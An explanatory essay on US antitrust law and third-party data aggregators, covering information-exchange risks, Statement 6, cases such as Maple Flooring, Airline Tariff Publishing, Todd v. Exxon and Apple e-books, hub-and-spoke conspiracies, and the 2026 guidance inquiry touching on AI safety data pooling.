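# Third-party aggregators of industry data: antitrust risk and the pooling of AI safety information

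## What a data aggregator does and when antitrust law objects

A data aggregator is an outside body that collects data from competing firms, combines it and gives the result to them or to others. Trade associations have long done this for their members, and consultancies, software companies and government statistical offices do it too. The firms that supply the data are contributors and whoever gets the result is a recipient, though often the same firms are both. Antitrust lawyers take an interest because competitors learn something about each other's business this way.

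For decades, US officials saw using an independent aggregator as a precaution against collusion. But in 2023 and 2024 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which served the meat industry, and RealPage, which served landlords, arguing that rivals had used the aggregators to coordinate. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have begun to pool accident reports and safety test results, and antitrust law applies to them too.

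### From five sets of books to one report

Suppose that five companies, A to E, make all the glass jars that a country's food producers buy. A charges $200 for a thousand standard jars, B $208, C $210, D $214 and E $218. None publishes its prices, and each bargains with its customers in private. A learns its rivals' prices mostly from those customers, who have reason to mention only the lowest quote they have had. The five companies now hire an aggregator, and their data passes through five steps.

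1. Collection. Each month every firm sends the aggregator its invoices, output, stocks and costs.
2. Standardising. A counts jars by the pallet and E by the thousand; C's prices include delivery and D's do not. The aggregator converts everything to one unit and one definition of the product, and queries figures that look wrong. Until it has done so the numbers are of little use to anyone but their owner.
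3. Combining. The aggregator adds the five prices, divides by five and gets $210.
4. Output. It sends out a report, which may hold only that average, or may also rank the firms, or may list each firm's price beside its name.
5. Advice. An analyst from the aggregator sits down with A's managers, goes through the report and suggests what they might do about it. The same analyst has seen the books of the other four.

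The least revealing output is a single line with the average price. From it, A learns that it sells for $10 less than the average and, by taking its own price out of the total, can work out that its four rivals average $212.50. E learns that it sells for $8 more than the average. If the report also ranks the firms, A learns that it is the cheapest of the five, which is much more useful than the average because a customer who objects to a higher price from A has no cheaper firm to turn to. If the report names the firms, each of them has the others' price lists.

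The problem with the analyst telling A that it could raise its price by $10 and keep its customers is where the analyst's knowledge came from, even if the advice is accurate.

### Why firms want benchmarks and regulators fear them

Companies have an innocent reason to buy such a report. FindLaw's *Benchmarking and the Antitrust Laws* defines benchmarking as a surveying technique that compares the business practices of two or more companies, and McEowen (2026) points out that businesses routinely measure themselves against industry averages to find where they are inefficient. Suppose A spends $62 on fuel per thousand jars and the industry average is $50. Without the report, A's managers could have gone on for years thinking their furnace was normal. Now they have a reason to repair it, and if they do, they can sell jars for less and still make money. The price line can also help buyers, since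 E might lower its price before its customers leave if it sees that it charges $8 more than the average.

The US Department of Justice made the contrary case in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the court filing that explains its settlement with Agri Stats. The central idea is "market observability", the extent to which firms can see their competitors' strategic choices, such as changes in price or output. Greater observability can weaken competition even if firms never collude, because a firm may decide not to cut its price if it expects rivals to notice and respond.

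Suppose C sells ten million jars a month at $210 per thousand and makes $40 on each thousand, or $400,000 in all. If it cuts its price to $200, it makes only $30 per thousand, but it takes customers from its rivals, sells fifteen million jars and makes $450,000. Once the rivals cut their prices too, C falls back to ten million jars and makes $300,000. The cut therefore earns C an extra $50,000 a month until its rivals find out and respond, and costs it $100,000 a month afterwards. If they take eighteen months, C is $300,000 better off after two years. If a monthly report lets them respond after one month, C is $2.25 million worse off, so a sensible manager leaves the price at $210. Food producers then pay more, even though the sellers have agreed to nothing.

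Suppose the five firms also have an understanding that none will go below its present price. Such understandings tend to break down because each member gains by secretly undercutting the others. The report helps the members detect this. When C drops to $200, the average falls from $210 to $208, and the four firms that held their prices can tell that another firm cut its price. If the report names the firms, they know it was C and can go after its best customers until it raises its price again. The Department of Justice calls this "monitoring and punishment" and adds that easy monitoring makes firms more willing to collude in the first place.

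Data on output and costs can serve much the same purpose as data on prices, because a firm that knows how many jars its rivals plan to make, or what they pay for fuel, can predict fairly well what they will charge. The Department of Justice sees a drawback even in the furnace example, because if rivals can copy an efficient firm quickly, firms have less reason to spend money on becoming efficient. The size of this effect must depend on the industry, and in many industries the gain from spreading good practice will be larger.

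Another worry is who may receive the data, which can matter as much as what is in it. If only the jar makers can buy the report, E's customers do not know that A sells the same jar for $18 less, while E's salesmen know exactly how far their price is from their competitors' and A's salesmen know how much room they have to raise theirs. If the food producers who buy the jars could also get the report, it would help them bargain prices down.

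The Department of Justice lists features that make an information exchange riskier. Data on price, output or cost is riskier than data that reveals nothing about strategy; figures for a single firm, product or place are riskier than broad averages; and recent figures are riskier than old ones. Averages and anonymous figures can still do harm, and whether a figure is old depends on the market. If the jar makers renew their contracts once a year, a price from several months ago is still current. The last feature on the list is reliability. Rivals can act on figures they trust, and an audit by a respected third party is one way to earn that trust.

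### What the law forbids

The main statute is the *Sherman Act* of 1890. Section 1 makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court long ago read the Act to cover only unreasonable restraints, according to a guide to the statutes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. Read literally, the section would cover almost any business contract, since a firm that promises goods to one buyer cannot sell them to another. The FTC's example of a harmless restraint is two people forming a partnership.

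Section 1 applies to agreements, not to what a firm does alone. If D reads E's price in a trade journal and raises its own to match, customers pay more, but D decided by itself, so it has not broken Section 1. The FTC tells businesses that they may collect competitors' prices from public sources. But an agreement needs no signature or meeting. Courts can infer one from conduct, and an agreement that nobody put into words can be as illegal as a written one. Rivals may also reach an agreement through a shared supplier, customer or adviser, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

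Courts judge agreements in two main ways. Under the per se rule, they treat some kinds of agreement as illegal without asking how they affected the market. These include agreements between rivals to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. The rivals may not justify such an agreement, so the jar makers could not argue that $210 was a fair price or that the industry was in trouble. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The jar buyers would have to show that the report led to higher prices or fewer jars. The jar makers would respond with evidence that it helped them mend furnaces, and the court would ask, among other things, whether they could have obtained the furnace data without the prices.

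Either rule can apply to a data pool. If the five have agreed to hold their prices and use the report to check on one another, the price agreement is illegal per se and the report is evidence of it. The Department of Justice describes information exchange as possible circumstantial evidence of such an agreement. If they agreed only to swap data, a plaintiff can still challenge that agreement as a stand-alone information exchange, claiming that the swap itself harmed competition. Courts judge that claim under the rule of reason. It is harder to prove than price fixing, but firms with no intention of fixing prices have more reason to think about it.

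Lawyers check the pool for competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public facts, such as prices, costs, output or plans, that would help a rival predict or match a firm's conduct. A 2014 FTC staff post gives the example of two hair-transplant companies whose chief executives the agency had accused of telling each other about future products, price floors, discounts and expansion plans. The agency could find no legitimate business purpose for the exchange. The post also describes a proposed database in which money transmitters would identify agents they had dropped for failing to comply with the law or with company policy. FTC staff did not intend to challenge it, because the data was unlikely to help anyone coordinate on price and would help the firms comply with money-laundering laws. Both cases involved rivals sharing company-specific facts, but they differed in what a rival could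 do with those facts.

### Who can sue

Four kinds of plaintiff can bring an antitrust case in the United States, and their powers differ. The table largely follows the scheme Collins (2022) uses in his antitrust course at Georgetown University.

| Plaintiff | Criminal charges | Orders to stop the conduct | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Yes | Yes | Only for the government's own losses |
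| FTC | No | Yes | No, though it can sometimes seek redress for consumers |
| State attorneys general | Under state law | Yes | Yes, on behalf of residents |
| Private parties | No | Yes | Yes, three times the loss |

Criminal penalties under the Sherman Act run up to $100 million for a corporation and ten years in prison for an individual, but prosecutors usually reserve them for deliberate and clear violations such as price fixing. The FTC enforces a separate statute against "unfair methods of competition" rather than the Sherman Act itself. The Supreme Court has held that every Sherman Act violation also violates that statute, so the difference seldom helps a defendant. States can sue under federal law or under their own.

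Private parties bring most of the cases, according to the FTC. Triple damages are a large part of the reason. If the jar report raised prices by $10 a thousand across sales of fifty million jars a month, buyers lost $500,000 a month and could claim three times that, $1.5 million, for each month the increase lasted.

None of these plaintiffs can make promises for the others, and each promises little about what it will do itself. A firm planning a data exchange can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the Department intends to challenge the plan. Under the Department's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, the letter gives only the Department's intention on the day of writing, does not cover firms that did not join the request, and leaves the Department free to sue later. The letter is still useful because the Department has never brought criminal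 charges over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure. FTC staff give similar opinions on what they would recommend to the Commission.

A settlement with a federal agency also does not necessarily stop states or private plaintiffs from suing. In the late 1980s the supermarket chain American Stores bought a large competitor after agreeing terms with the FTC. California sued over the same merger, and in *California v. American Stores Co* (1990) the Supreme Court held that the state could ask a court to undo the deal. Greystar, the largest landlord in the United States, agreed to settle with the Justice Department over rent-setting software, but at least three states kept up their claims, according to *Nation's largest landlord settles with DOJ, but state price-fixing suits continue* (Weingarten, 2025). By November 2025, Greystar had agreed to pay $7 million to nine states and $50 million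 to end a class action, a suit on behalf of a large group of claimants (Fortune, 2025). The Justice Department wrote that its settlement with Agri Stats "neither impairs nor assists" private claims for damages.

An aggregator and its contributors therefore need an arrangement they could defend against any of these plaintiffs, and official views on how much an aggregator helps have varied. In its guide for trade associations, the FTC advises that aggregated data raises fewer concerns when an independent third party manages it, though it also warns that forming an association does not shield its members. More recently, the Justice Department argued in a private case about Agri Stats and pork producers that aggregation by itself does not make an exchange safe, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The example of the jar makers supports both views. Their aggregator can strip out names,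 hold back recent figures and refuse to pass on prices, and the five rivals could not be trusted to do any of this themselves. It also puts their figures into a common form, checks them and sends them out on schedule, which they would have found hard to manage on their own. A neutral aggregator may therefore remove the danger of collusion or make collusion easier to organise.

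## How third-party aggregation became the accepted safeguard, 1925 to 2023

Before data companies existed, the aggregator was usually the secretary of a trade association. In the early 1920s the Supreme Court twice ruled against competitors who had pooled their figures through a common office. In one case, members of a hardwood association reported every sale, including the buyer's name and address, and the association's secretary urged them to cut production and raise prices. In the other, linseed oil makers agreed, under threat of financial penalties, to charge the prices they had filed with a central bureau until they notified it of a change. The bureau passed each change on to the other members and kept its reports secret from buyers. After these decisions, trade associations had reason to wonder whether they could safely collect statistics at all.

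### Maple flooring

The U.S. Supreme Court answered this question in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Assn. v. United States* (1925). The case involved twenty-two firms that, by the government's estimate, made 70 percent of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring. Each week they reported the price, quantity and grade of every sale to their association's secretary, and each month they reported their stocks, production and orders. The secretary sent back summaries, calculated the average cost of each grade and issued a booklet of freight rates from Cadillac, Michigan, to more than five thousand destinations. The government argued that the members could all add the same freight rate to the same average cost and so charge the same price. It also pointed out that an earlier association of much the same firms had adopted a minimum price of cost plus 10 percent, with penalties for anyone who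 sold below it.

The Court nevertheless reversed an order dissolving the association, with three justices dissenting. The government had not alleged any agreement on prices, and the evidence showed that members usually charged less than non-members. Justice Stone, who wrote for the majority, also examined what the secretary disclosed. The reports covered only completed sales. They omitted customers' names and current price quotations and, from July 1923, four months after the government sued, the numbers that identified each mill. The same figures went to the Commerce Department, to banks and to trade journals that at least 90 percent of the members' customers read. Stone reasoned that competition suffers when firms use such information to act together, and limited the ruling to associations that gather and share it "openly and fairly".

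*Decision of Supreme Court in Maple Flooring Case Great Help to Trade*, an article in a lumber trade paper, called the ruling the most important for trade associations in recent years. Justice McReynolds, dissenting, thought that firms required to reveal the details of their business to one another would eventually stop competing.

The decision relied on the facts that the figures were old, that they did not identify the mills and that buyers could read them too. The secretary who aggregated them worked for the flooring makers, so the aggregator's independence played no part. When federal officials wrote their own list of safeguards seventy years later, they put an outside manager first and left out buyers' access to the figures.

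### Statement 6

The list came from health care. *Health Care Antitrust Without the Health Care Guidelines* (Lomax and Dunlop, 2023) describes how rising costs in the 1980s and 1990s pushed American hospitals and doctors into mergers, joint ventures and other cooperation. Some providers complained that they could not tell which of these the antitrust agencies would challenge. In September 1993 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) responded with six policy statements, one of which covered hospitals' exchanges of price and cost information. The agencies revised the set in 1994 and again in 1996, according to the introduction to the FTC's *Statements of Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy*. The 1994 revision extended the text on information exchange, which lawyers know as Statement 6, from hospitals to health-care providers generally, and the 1996 revision left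 it unchanged.

In it the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission described a safety zone, a set of conditions under which they would not challenge an exchange "absent extraordinary circumstances". The zone covered written surveys of health-care prices, or of the pay of health-care workers, that met these conditions:

1. A third party manages the survey. The agencies' examples were a purchaser, a government agency, a health-care consultant, an academic institution and a trade association.
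2. The information that contributors supply is based on data more than three months old.
3. At least five contributors stand behind each statistic, no contributor accounts for more than 25 percent of it by weight, and no recipient can identify what any one contributor charges or pays.

The agencies explained the conditions only as a group, though the purpose of each is easy to see. The agencies wanted to let a hospital find out whether its prices or wages were out of line with the market, without giving competing hospitals a way to discuss or coordinate prices.

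Hospitals that run their own survey have to read one another's answers, and the people reading them may also set prices. An outside manager makes that exchange unnecessary. But the agencies required little independence from the hospitals. A trade association qualified as a third party even though the competing firms were its members and paid its staff.

The three-month rule makes a survey a poor guide to what a rival charges today and delays the discovery of a price cut, but the delay may be too short to make the cut profitable. The jar maker C, for example, gains $50,000 a month from a price cut until its rivals respond and loses $100,000 a month afterwards. If they respond after three months, C is still $1.95 million worse off over two years. The cut would be profitable over that period only if they took more than sixteen months to respond. A fixed age is easy to apply, but it does much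 less for competition in a market where firms react slowly and retaliate for a long time.

The minimum of five contributors makes it harder for a participant to work out its rivals' prices from the average. With only two contributors, a hospital that knows its own price can calculate the other's exactly, and with three it can still learn a good deal. The 25 percent limit is there because if one contributor does most of the business, the average will follow that firm's prices. The ban on identifying contributors covers surveys that meet both numerical limits but still reveal a firm's price. For example, if a survey of eight hospitals prints the highest price and everyone in town knows which hospital is the most expensive, they can tell what that hospital charges.

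The five jar makers each sell a fifth of the jars, so an average of their prices would meet both numerical limits. A monthly report built on last month's invoices would use data that was too recent, and one that listed each firm's price by name would identify the contributors. The agencies did not address analysts who take the report to a client and suggest how to act on it. Contributors could also meet every condition without letting buyers see the results.

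Two neighbouring statements show that the Department of Justice and the FTC thought the danger lay in competitors seeing each other's current fees. Under Statement 5, providers could jointly give current fees to the insurers and employers who paid them, but the providers themselves could see only figures that met the same three conditions. The agencies were much less strict about medical data that contained no fees. A medical society could collect its members' results for a particular procedure and pass them to a purchaser without an outside manager, a minimum age for the data or a minimum number of contributors, provided that the doctors did not threaten a boycott if the purchaser refused to cover the procedure. This is the closest thing in the statements to a pool of safety data.

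The agencies promised to weigh harm against benefit for conduct outside the safety zone, as under the rule of reason. They considered an exchange of future prices very likely to be anticompetitive, and an agreement on prices remained illegal per se. The zones covered only part of what the agencies were unlikely to challenge. Some people had taken them to mark the limits of what the law allowed, and the agencies wrote that "this view is incorrect".

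### From hospitals to everyone else

Statement 6 applied only to health care, but lawyers in other industries had nothing so precise. Two lawyers can disagree about how a client's facts compare with those in a court opinion on flooring, while anyone with a spreadsheet can check whether a statistic has five contributors. Health-care lawyers came to treat the conditions as a checklist. Epstein Becker Green, in its *Antitrust Byte*, told providers that the three conditions "need to be satisfied" to stay inside the safety zone. Providers organised their data sharing this way for nearly thirty years, according to Frier Levitt's *What the DOJ Agri Stats Settlement Means for Healthcare Information Exchanges*.

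For *The Prompt* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned a panel that included former officials from seven administrations. One panelist recalled that antitrust lawyers had relied on Statement 6 "not only in health care, but across a broad swath of industries", and had relied on it more than on the agencies' general guidelines for collaboration between competitors.

The agencies had made a promise about their own conduct toward one industry, and it did not bind courts or private plaintiffs. Lawyers in other industries adopted the conditions, though the promise did not cover their clients. A manufacturer that met the conditions had good evidence of what officials considered low risk, but no assurance from them. Two cases from the same period might have made people more cautious about the third party's role.

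### Airline fares

In December 1992, nine months before the first health-care statements, the Department of Justice sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP). Nearly every US airline sent ATP its domestic fares at least once each working day, and ATP distributed them to the other airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. The Department said when it announced the suit that the eight airlines were among ATP's joint owners.

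The Department of Justice, in *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994), described how the airlines had turned a price list into a means of negotiation. An airline could attach to a fare a "first ticket date", when it would go on sale, a "last ticket date", when sales would end, and a footnote code. To propose an increase, an airline filed a higher fare with a first ticket date in the future. No passenger could buy at the new fare yet, so the airline lost no sales by proposing it. Rivals that agreed filed the same fare with the same date. If some held out, the others postponed the date while they bargained, and sometimes cut fares on routes that mattered to the holdouts.

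In April 1989 American Airlines was offering discounts on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta decided to offer them on all its flights on that route. American matched Delta, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed a version of the discount that would begin later and was limited to two flights. At the same time it filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same footnote code and last ticket date. A Delta employee called the Atlanta fares "obvious retaliation". Delta withdrew its discounts and filed new ones limited to two flights, and American then withdrew the Atlanta fares early. The price of a round trip between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travellers.

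The Department identified more than fifty such agreements. Its economic expert estimated that one of them cost passengers at least $11 million in 29 of the 400 markets it affected. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that investigators put the total at up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992. The airlines settled, so no court tested these figures at trial. Ticket dates could in principle have warned passengers of a coming fare increase, but the Department found them inaccurate 54 percent of the time.

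The Department brought two claims. The first accused the airlines of fixing prices, which is illegal per se. The second, under the rule of reason, accused the airlines and ATP of agreeing to run a system that made coordination easier than it needed to be. It made ATP a defendant and did not require proof that anyone had agreed on a particular fare.

The remaining defendants' consent decree, which the court entered in August 1994, barred ATP from distributing any fare with a first ticket date. ATP also could not show airlines a fare change before sending it to the reservation systems, or update airlines more often than at least one of those systems updated its own data. These last two rules addressed unequal access to fare information. Fares were public, but travel agents saw one market at a time and never saw the footnote codes, while the airlines' computers sorted the whole database every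 day. In August 2004, days before the ten-year decree was due to expire, the Department of Justice asked the court to hold American in civil contempt (*U.S. v. American Airlines*, 2004). The two sides filed a proposed settlement the same day, and the court issued the final settlement order in September.

ATP passed on fares, including future ones, with the airlines' names attached and without combining them, so a lawyer could tell clients that the airlines would have failed nearly every condition in Statement 6. They would have met the third-party condition, at least as loosely as the agencies had framed it, because an outside company handled all the data. But that did not stop the company's owners from using it to bargain.

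### Oil company salaries

The companies in *Todd v. Exxon* used an intermediary that they did not own. Roberta Todd sued on behalf of Exxon's managers, professionals and technical staff, alleging that Exxon and thirteen other companies had regularly shared detailed salary information and used it to hold pay down. According to *Todd v. Exxon Corp* (2001), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, the fourteen companies accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the oil and petrochemical industry's revenue and about the same share of its workers. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Todd v. Exxon Corporation*, the companies used surveys and meetings, and the consultancy Towers Perrin compiled, analysed and distributed the results.

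Here the firms were buying labour, so the harm was lower salaries rather than higher prices. A company that does not know what its rivals pay has to offer enough to be sure of keeping its engineers. Once it knows, it can just match them, and if all fourteen companies do this, nobody bids salaries up.

A trial judge dismissed the case, and in December 2001 the Second Circuit revived it. The companies had not given the data to the public or to their employees. If they had, Judge Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a passage quoted in PLANSPONSOR's *Salary Data Practices Fuel Antitrust Lawsuit*, it could have helped to "mitigate any anti-competitive effects of the exchange". An engineer who knows that a rival pays more can ask for a raise or leave. In 1925 the Supreme Court had likewise given weight to the fact that the flooring makers' customers could read the statistics, but the agencies had left this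 consideration out of Statement 6.

The appeals court decided only that Todd had alleged enough to continue, not that the surveys had lowered anyone's pay. Lawyers took the ruling as a reason to run surveys more carefully. The law firm Venable (2002) told trade associations that it showed the importance of adopting proper procedures and following them. But other plaintiffs could now use the theory, and Littler, an employment law firm, later observed that nurses suing over their pay appeared to be modelling their claims on Todd's. Statement 6 had been written for surveys of health-care wages, but the agencies' promise did not prevent private suits.

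### The withdrawals of 2023 and 2024

On February 2, 2023, Doha Mekki, a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, announced that the division was withdrawing three health-care policy documents, including the 1996 statements. The FTC withdrew the statements that July. The National Law Review, in *Justice Department Changes Antitrust Policies for Evaluating Statistical and Other Information Exchange*, reported that Mekki doubted whether the usual criteria were sufficient: the number of contributors, the degree of aggregation, the use of a third-party consultant and the three-month age of the data. She argued that an exchange through an intermediary can have the same effect as a direct one, and that modern software can get more out of old data than people expected in the 1990s.

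The airline and oil cases support her view of intermediaries. Her point about old data is also sound, because a figure of little use to a manager may still improve a program that has years of such figures from every competitor. These were good reasons not to treat the conditions as sufficient, but weaker reasons to remove them without a replacement, since an exchange that fails the conditions is usually riskier than one that meets them.

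On December 11, 2024, the agencies also withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaborations among competitors, which covered joint ventures and similar projects in every industry. The guidelines included a safety zone for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market, though it excluded price fixing and other agreements that are illegal per se. The agencies said the guidelines did not address newer business arrangements and technologies such as artificial intelligence, and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the antitrust statutes.

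Two FTC commissioners objected. Melissa Holyoak wrote that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark", since the agencies had neither offered a replacement nor said one was coming. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, argued that guidance should let the public know the Commission's position. In *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations*, the International Center for Law & Economics argued that the zones were never presented as changing the statutes. Officials had used them to say where they did not intend to spend their time, which no statute prevents.

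This seems right but incomplete, because officials can also change their minds about where to spend their time, particularly if firms have come to treat an enforcement policy as a permit. The center's larger claim is that the damage lies in projects that firms shrink, delay or never start because they cannot predict how the agencies will react. That is plausible but hard to measure. The center's evidence is mostly companies saying that they would cooperate more if the rules were clearer, which they have an interest in saying.

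The agencies kept one relevant document, a 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research and advocacy group.

### The 2026 inquiry

On February 23, 2026, the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance on collaborations among competitors. They asked, among other things, whether algorithmic pricing and data sharing needed guidance of their own. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, said that effective enforcement depends on clear rules. The International Center for Law & Economics asked the agencies to restore the 20 percent zone and add safe harbours for some kinds of data sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wanted a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security.

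In early July 2026 the agencies were still revising the guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and nothing had yet replaced the 2000 document or Statement 6. Several members of the Chamber's panel wanted safety zones back, and one asked specifically for an updated Statement 6. They disagreed about what a new zone should contain. One wanted bright-line rules to cite to clients. Another thought the agencies should give firms standards for judging their own risk, and could do without a fixed number of competitors or a fixed age for the data. The same panelist said that the case law had been less clear than officials claimed when they withdrew the old guidance, and had become even less clear since.

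## How an intermediary can join rivals in one agreement

Whatever new guidance the agencies write, anyone who sues under Section 1 still has to prove an agreement. Aggregators make this harder to prove, because each client signs its own contract with the aggregator and the clients may never speak to one another. Lawyers call such a contract vertical, because the two parties operate at different levels of the market, and courts generally judge it under the rule of reason. An agreement between rivals is horizontal, and if it fixes prices it is normally illegal per se.

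In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, an intermediary (the hub) makes a vertical agreement with each of several rivals (the spokes), and the rivals also have a horizontal understanding among themselves, which lawyers call the rim. Rivals seldom put that understanding in writing, so courts have to decide whether the rivals' behaviour makes sense without it.

### Cinemas, toys and e-books

In 1934 Interstate Circuit ran nearly all the first-run cinemas in six Texas cities and charged 40 cents or more for a good seat at night. Independent cinemas showed the same films later, mostly for 15 cents or less and often as double bills. In July Interstate's manager, R. J. O'Donnell, wrote to the eight companies that distributed about 75 percent of the country's best feature films. He said Interstate would keep showing their films at full price only if they stopped the later cinemas from charging adults less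 than 25 cents in the evening or showing the films in double bills. Each letter listed all eight companies as addressees. All eight accepted the terms for four of the six cities. The government sued, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939).

The government had no evidence that the distributors had discussed the letter with one another, but the Court inferred an agreement by five votes to three. Applied Antitrust's *The Seminal Conspiracy Cases* sets out the reasoning of Justice Stone, who also wrote the 1925 flooring decision. A distributor that imposed the new terms alone risked losing the independent cinemas' business, while all eight could expect to earn more if they moved together. Each knew that the others had the same letter, and they then adopted the same terms in identical language, although other parts of their contracts with Interstate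 varied and were confidential. At trial they called local managers to deny any agreement but did not call the executives who would have known. Stone held that competitors conspire if they accept an invitation to a common plan knowing that it calls for joint action.

In *Interstate Circuit and Conspiracy Theories* (2019), the legal scholar Barak Orbach rejects as a myth the usual account of the case, in which a strong customer's letter brought eight independent suppliers into line. One of the eight, Paramount, partly owned the cinema company, Interstate, which negotiated the deal with its parent and its parent's rivals. The Court mentioned the affiliation. If Orbach is right, the letter mattered less than in the textbook account, and the case gives weaker support for inferring an agreement from a circular and matching replies.

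In the early 1990s, warehouse clubs such as Costco were selling popular toys at low mark-ups, and Toys "R" Us, the biggest US toy retailer, wanted them to stop. According to the FTC's *Opinion of the Commission* (1998), it approached every manufacturer that supplied both it and the clubs. It induced many to agree, "with TRU and each other", to sell the clubs nothing or to sell to them on worse terms, so that shoppers could not compare prices. The manufacturers were reluctant because the clubs were a growing outlet, and any manufacturer that pulled out on its own would lose those sales to its competitors. Toys "R" Us overcame this by carrying assurances from one manufacturer to another that each would pull out if the others did.

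Toys "R" Us also policed the arrangement. Manufacturers complained to the retailer when they caught a competitor selling to the clubs. According to an FTC (1998) news release, the retailer then threatened to stop buying from that competitor until it complied.

FTC commissioner Orson Swindle (1998), in *Toys "R" Us, Inc*, accepted that the retailer had made a deal with each manufacturer but saw a "paucity of evidence" that the manufacturers had made one among themselves. He thought the strong evidence for the separate deals counted against a wider conspiracy, since a toy maker might well give in to its largest customer whatever its competitors were doing. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, sided with the FTC majority in 2000. Mondaq's *Hub-and-Spoke Antitrust Conspiracies and the Classic Case of Toys "R" Us* notes that the judges upheld the finding because substantial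 evidence supported it, which is a more lenient test than whether they would have reached the same finding themselves.

Swindle's objection is much harder to make against Apple. In late 2009 Apple wanted an e-book shop ready for the launch of the iPad on January 27, 2010. Amazon had about 90 percent of the market and sold new releases and bestsellers for $9.99, which was about what it paid for them or less. The six largest publishers hated that price because they feared readers would get used to it, but no publisher believed it could change Amazon's mind alone. Apple offered all six the same contract, under which the publisher would set the price of each e-book, up to a cap that was usually $12.99 or $14.99, and Apple would keep 30 percent. A "most-favoured-nation" clause required the publisher to lower the price in Apple's shop whenever another shop sold a new release for less.

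*United States v. Apple, Inc* (Livingston, 2015), the opinion of the federal appeals court in New York, explained the price-matching clause with the example of a hardback listed at $25. Amazon paid the publisher about $12.50 for the e-book. If Apple sold it for $12.99, the publisher's 70 percent share came to about $9. If Amazon kept charging $9.99, Apple's price dropped to match and the publisher got about $7. A publisher that signed alone would therefore earn less and still have no control over the price. It could gain that control only if enough other publishers signed that together they could force the same terms on Amazon.

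Apple made sure each publisher knew the others were joining. Eddy Cue, who ran the negotiations, testified that he had tried to assure the publishers "that they weren't going to be alone". He told them from the outset that the shop would open only if enough publishers joined and that all of them would get the same terms, and he then kept them informed of who had signed. Penguin's chief executive said he would join only if four others did. Cue phoned him on January 25, and within an hour the Penguin executive had phoned the head of Simon & Schuster. Penguin signed that afternoon. Over three days that month, the chief executives of the five publishers that eventually joined called one another 34 times.

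All five publishers then moved Amazon to the new terms. The Justice Department's expert found that the average price of their e-books rose by 23.9 percent in a year. Random House, which had stayed out, saw almost no change in the price of its new releases and bestsellers over the first five months.

Apple argued that it had signed five separate contracts, each in its own interest, and had only taken advantage of what the publishers already wanted. Livingston accepted that the contract terms could be lawful in other circumstances, but she reasoned that a party can join a conspiracy for its own reasons, and concluded that Apple had organised this one. The dissenting judge, Dennis Jacobs, agreed that Apple had organised it, but would have applied the rule of reason because Apple was a retailer trying to enter a market that Amazon dominated. Livingston replied that the choice of rule depends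 on the kind of restraint, whatever level of the market a participant works at. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Second Circuit Affirms District Court Ruling Against Apple in E-Books Price-Fixing Suit*, saw a possible conflict with other appeals courts, but the Supreme Court declined to hear Apple's appeal in 2016. On Livingston's reasoning, an aggregator that organises a price agreement faces the per se rule even if it sells nothing in its clients' market.

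### Wheels without a rim

Computer makers accepted limits on what they could do with competing software in return for a discount on Microsoft Windows. A plaintiff sued Microsoft, Compaq, Dell and a third manufacturer for a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. In *Dickson v. Microsoft*, Judge Williams (2002), writing for a divided federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case because the plaintiff had not claimed that the manufacturers had any agreement with one another. That left a "rimless wheel", which the law treats as a separate conspiracy for each spoke. The court therefore had to assess each manufacturer's contract separately, and the plaintiff had not shown that any one of them was large enough to harm the market. Dell's reason to accept the discount also did not depend on whether Compaq got one.

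In the *Musical Instruments* case of 2015, guitar buyers sued Guitar Center, the largest American retailer of instruments, along with several manufacturers and their trade association. Guitar Center had pressed the manufacturers to set minimum advertised prices, which made it harder for smaller shops to undercut it. As evidence of an agreement among the manufacturers, the buyers pointed to the manufacturers' similar policies and their attendance at the association's meetings. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal of the suit, with one judge dissenting. It reasoned that each manufacturer had reason enough to keep its biggest customer happy, that they had adopted their policies over several years rather than all at once, and that attending the meetings was not evidence of an agreement.

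This is Swindle's argument, and the court in the guitar case accepted it. In both the guitar and toy cases, a dominant retailer pressured its suppliers and they gave in. But the FTC had testimony and documents about assurances that passed through Toys "R" Us, whereas the guitar buyers lost before they could gather such evidence. A plaintiff who can see only the contracts and the prices may be unable to tell whether the suppliers each gave in to pressure separately or coordinated with one another.

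Courts have also protected ordinary communication between a company and its trading partners. In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case in which Monsanto had dropped a herbicide distributor after other distributors complained of its low prices. The Court held that complaints alone do not prove a price agreement and that the plaintiff needed evidence of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". An aggregator may likewise hear one client complain about another's prices without joining a conspiracy. The risk begins when its staff pass the complaint to the other client and come back with a promise, as Toys "R" Us did.

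### A test for the rim

In the cases where courts found a rim, each spoke knew that the others were taking part, and its own participation made sense only if they did. The five jar makers illustrate the second condition. C sells ten million jars a month at $210 a thousand and earns $400,000. If it alone raises its price to $220 and loses half its customers, it makes $50 on each thousand but sells only five million jars, and earns $250,000. If all five charge $220 and the food producers have nowhere else to buy, C keeps selling ten million jars and earns $500,000. C therefore has no reason to charge $220 unless it expects the others to do the same.

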